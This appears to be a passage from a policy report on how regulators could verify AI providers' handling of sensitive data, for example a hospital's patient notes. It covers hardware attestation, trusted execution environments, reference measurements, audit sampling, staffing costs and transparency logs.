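The four deployable mechanisms all require the regulator to trust the operator or the model's output about itself. Three other mechanisms would reduce the need for trust but are not ready for ordinary use. A regulator that required only what companies can already supply would therefore get more information but little independent evidence that it was true.

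The most important finding for the hospital is that Google and Amazon rent out machines with TEEs but don't let customers attest the models offered through their main AI services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI. A hospital that pays for one of these services therefore cannot attest the server that processes its patients' notes, although an iPhone can attest the server that summarises its owner's e-mail. The hospital could rent a machine with a TEE and run an open model on it, but it would need engineers to maintain it.

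Ansari attributes the gap to companies' product decisions, since the technology exists, and estimates that a regulator could require attested inference within two to three years. The estimate seems reasonable given what Apple and Meta have built. The study did not cover Microsoft's Azure service, and OpenAI has since said it is testing private inference, so the finding may soon be out of date. The rating for zero-knowledge proofs implies five to ten years of work, which already looks too pessimistic given FlashProve and Sable.

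The study also looked at records of where a request was processed. These show which region a provider sent the request to, but they do not prove where the chip that processed it was. A regulator asking an AI company the question that Ireland asked TikTok would again be relying on the company's own records.

Many of the ratings depend on the operator being honest. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against an operator with a state's resources. The other three, including attestation, offer only partial protection. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two, both verification mechanisms in the top category.

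Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found the same reliance on self-reporting in rules about how much computing power companies use to train models. The EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical means of checking the figures. Ansari argues that regulators should aim for tamper-evident hardware, following the example of nuclear inspections, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. The same goal makes sense for data access, because an operator that expects violations to leave evidence has a reason to comply.

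### How a regulator could check an attestation itself

A health regulator may want to check the hospital's assistant without relying on the software company's description. Verifying the signatures is easy, but the regulator also needs access to the live service, a trustworthy list of expected measurements, and people who can judge what the measured software does.

The regulator should choose its own nonces and connect as an ordinary customer, without warning. If 2% of the servers run unapproved software, checking 150 servers chosen at random would find at least one about 95% of the time. But a dishonest operator could use its load balancer to route new customers away from those servers. Requiring the hospital's gateway to check every server before sending data would be a much stronger safeguard. The regulator could then concentrate on testing the gateway and deciding which measurements the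 gateway should accept.

Those expected measurements are called reference values. If the software company supplies them, the regulator can confirm only that the company is running the software it claims to run. To obtain them independently, the regulator needs the source code, the exact build tools and a reproducible build. It also needs the chipmakers' root certificates, the versions of their firmware that contain current security fixes, and their lists of revoked keys. Checking the promises about permitted records and recipients requires reference values that cover the access rules as well as the program.

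A company that updates its software every three weeks produces about 17 versions a year. Under the AI Act, a regulator can get the source code only by making a reasoned request after other methods have failed, which is far too slow for checking every version. The regulator would need an agreement with the company or a new rule requiring the company to submit each release.

Staff would be the greatest expense. NCC Group needed 115 person-days to examine WhatsApp's Private Processing. At that rate, an authority that supervised 50 such services would need about 26 full-time staff to examine each one once a year, not counting updates. Few national authorities are likely to have that many specialists in TEEs. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendments says that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it sets no number. The AI Office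 can hire outside auditors and recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but it seems unable to recover them from companies that comply.

Authorities could save much of this work by sharing it. One of them could examine a release, compile it and publish a signed statement of its measurement, and every hospital's gateway could then refuse to send data to any other version. The measurement is a hash, which would not reveal the company's code, so publishing it should be compatible with the authority's duty of confidentiality. The authority would have to put each approval in a transparency log, because otherwise a government could order it to approve a special version for one hospital without anyone else finding out.
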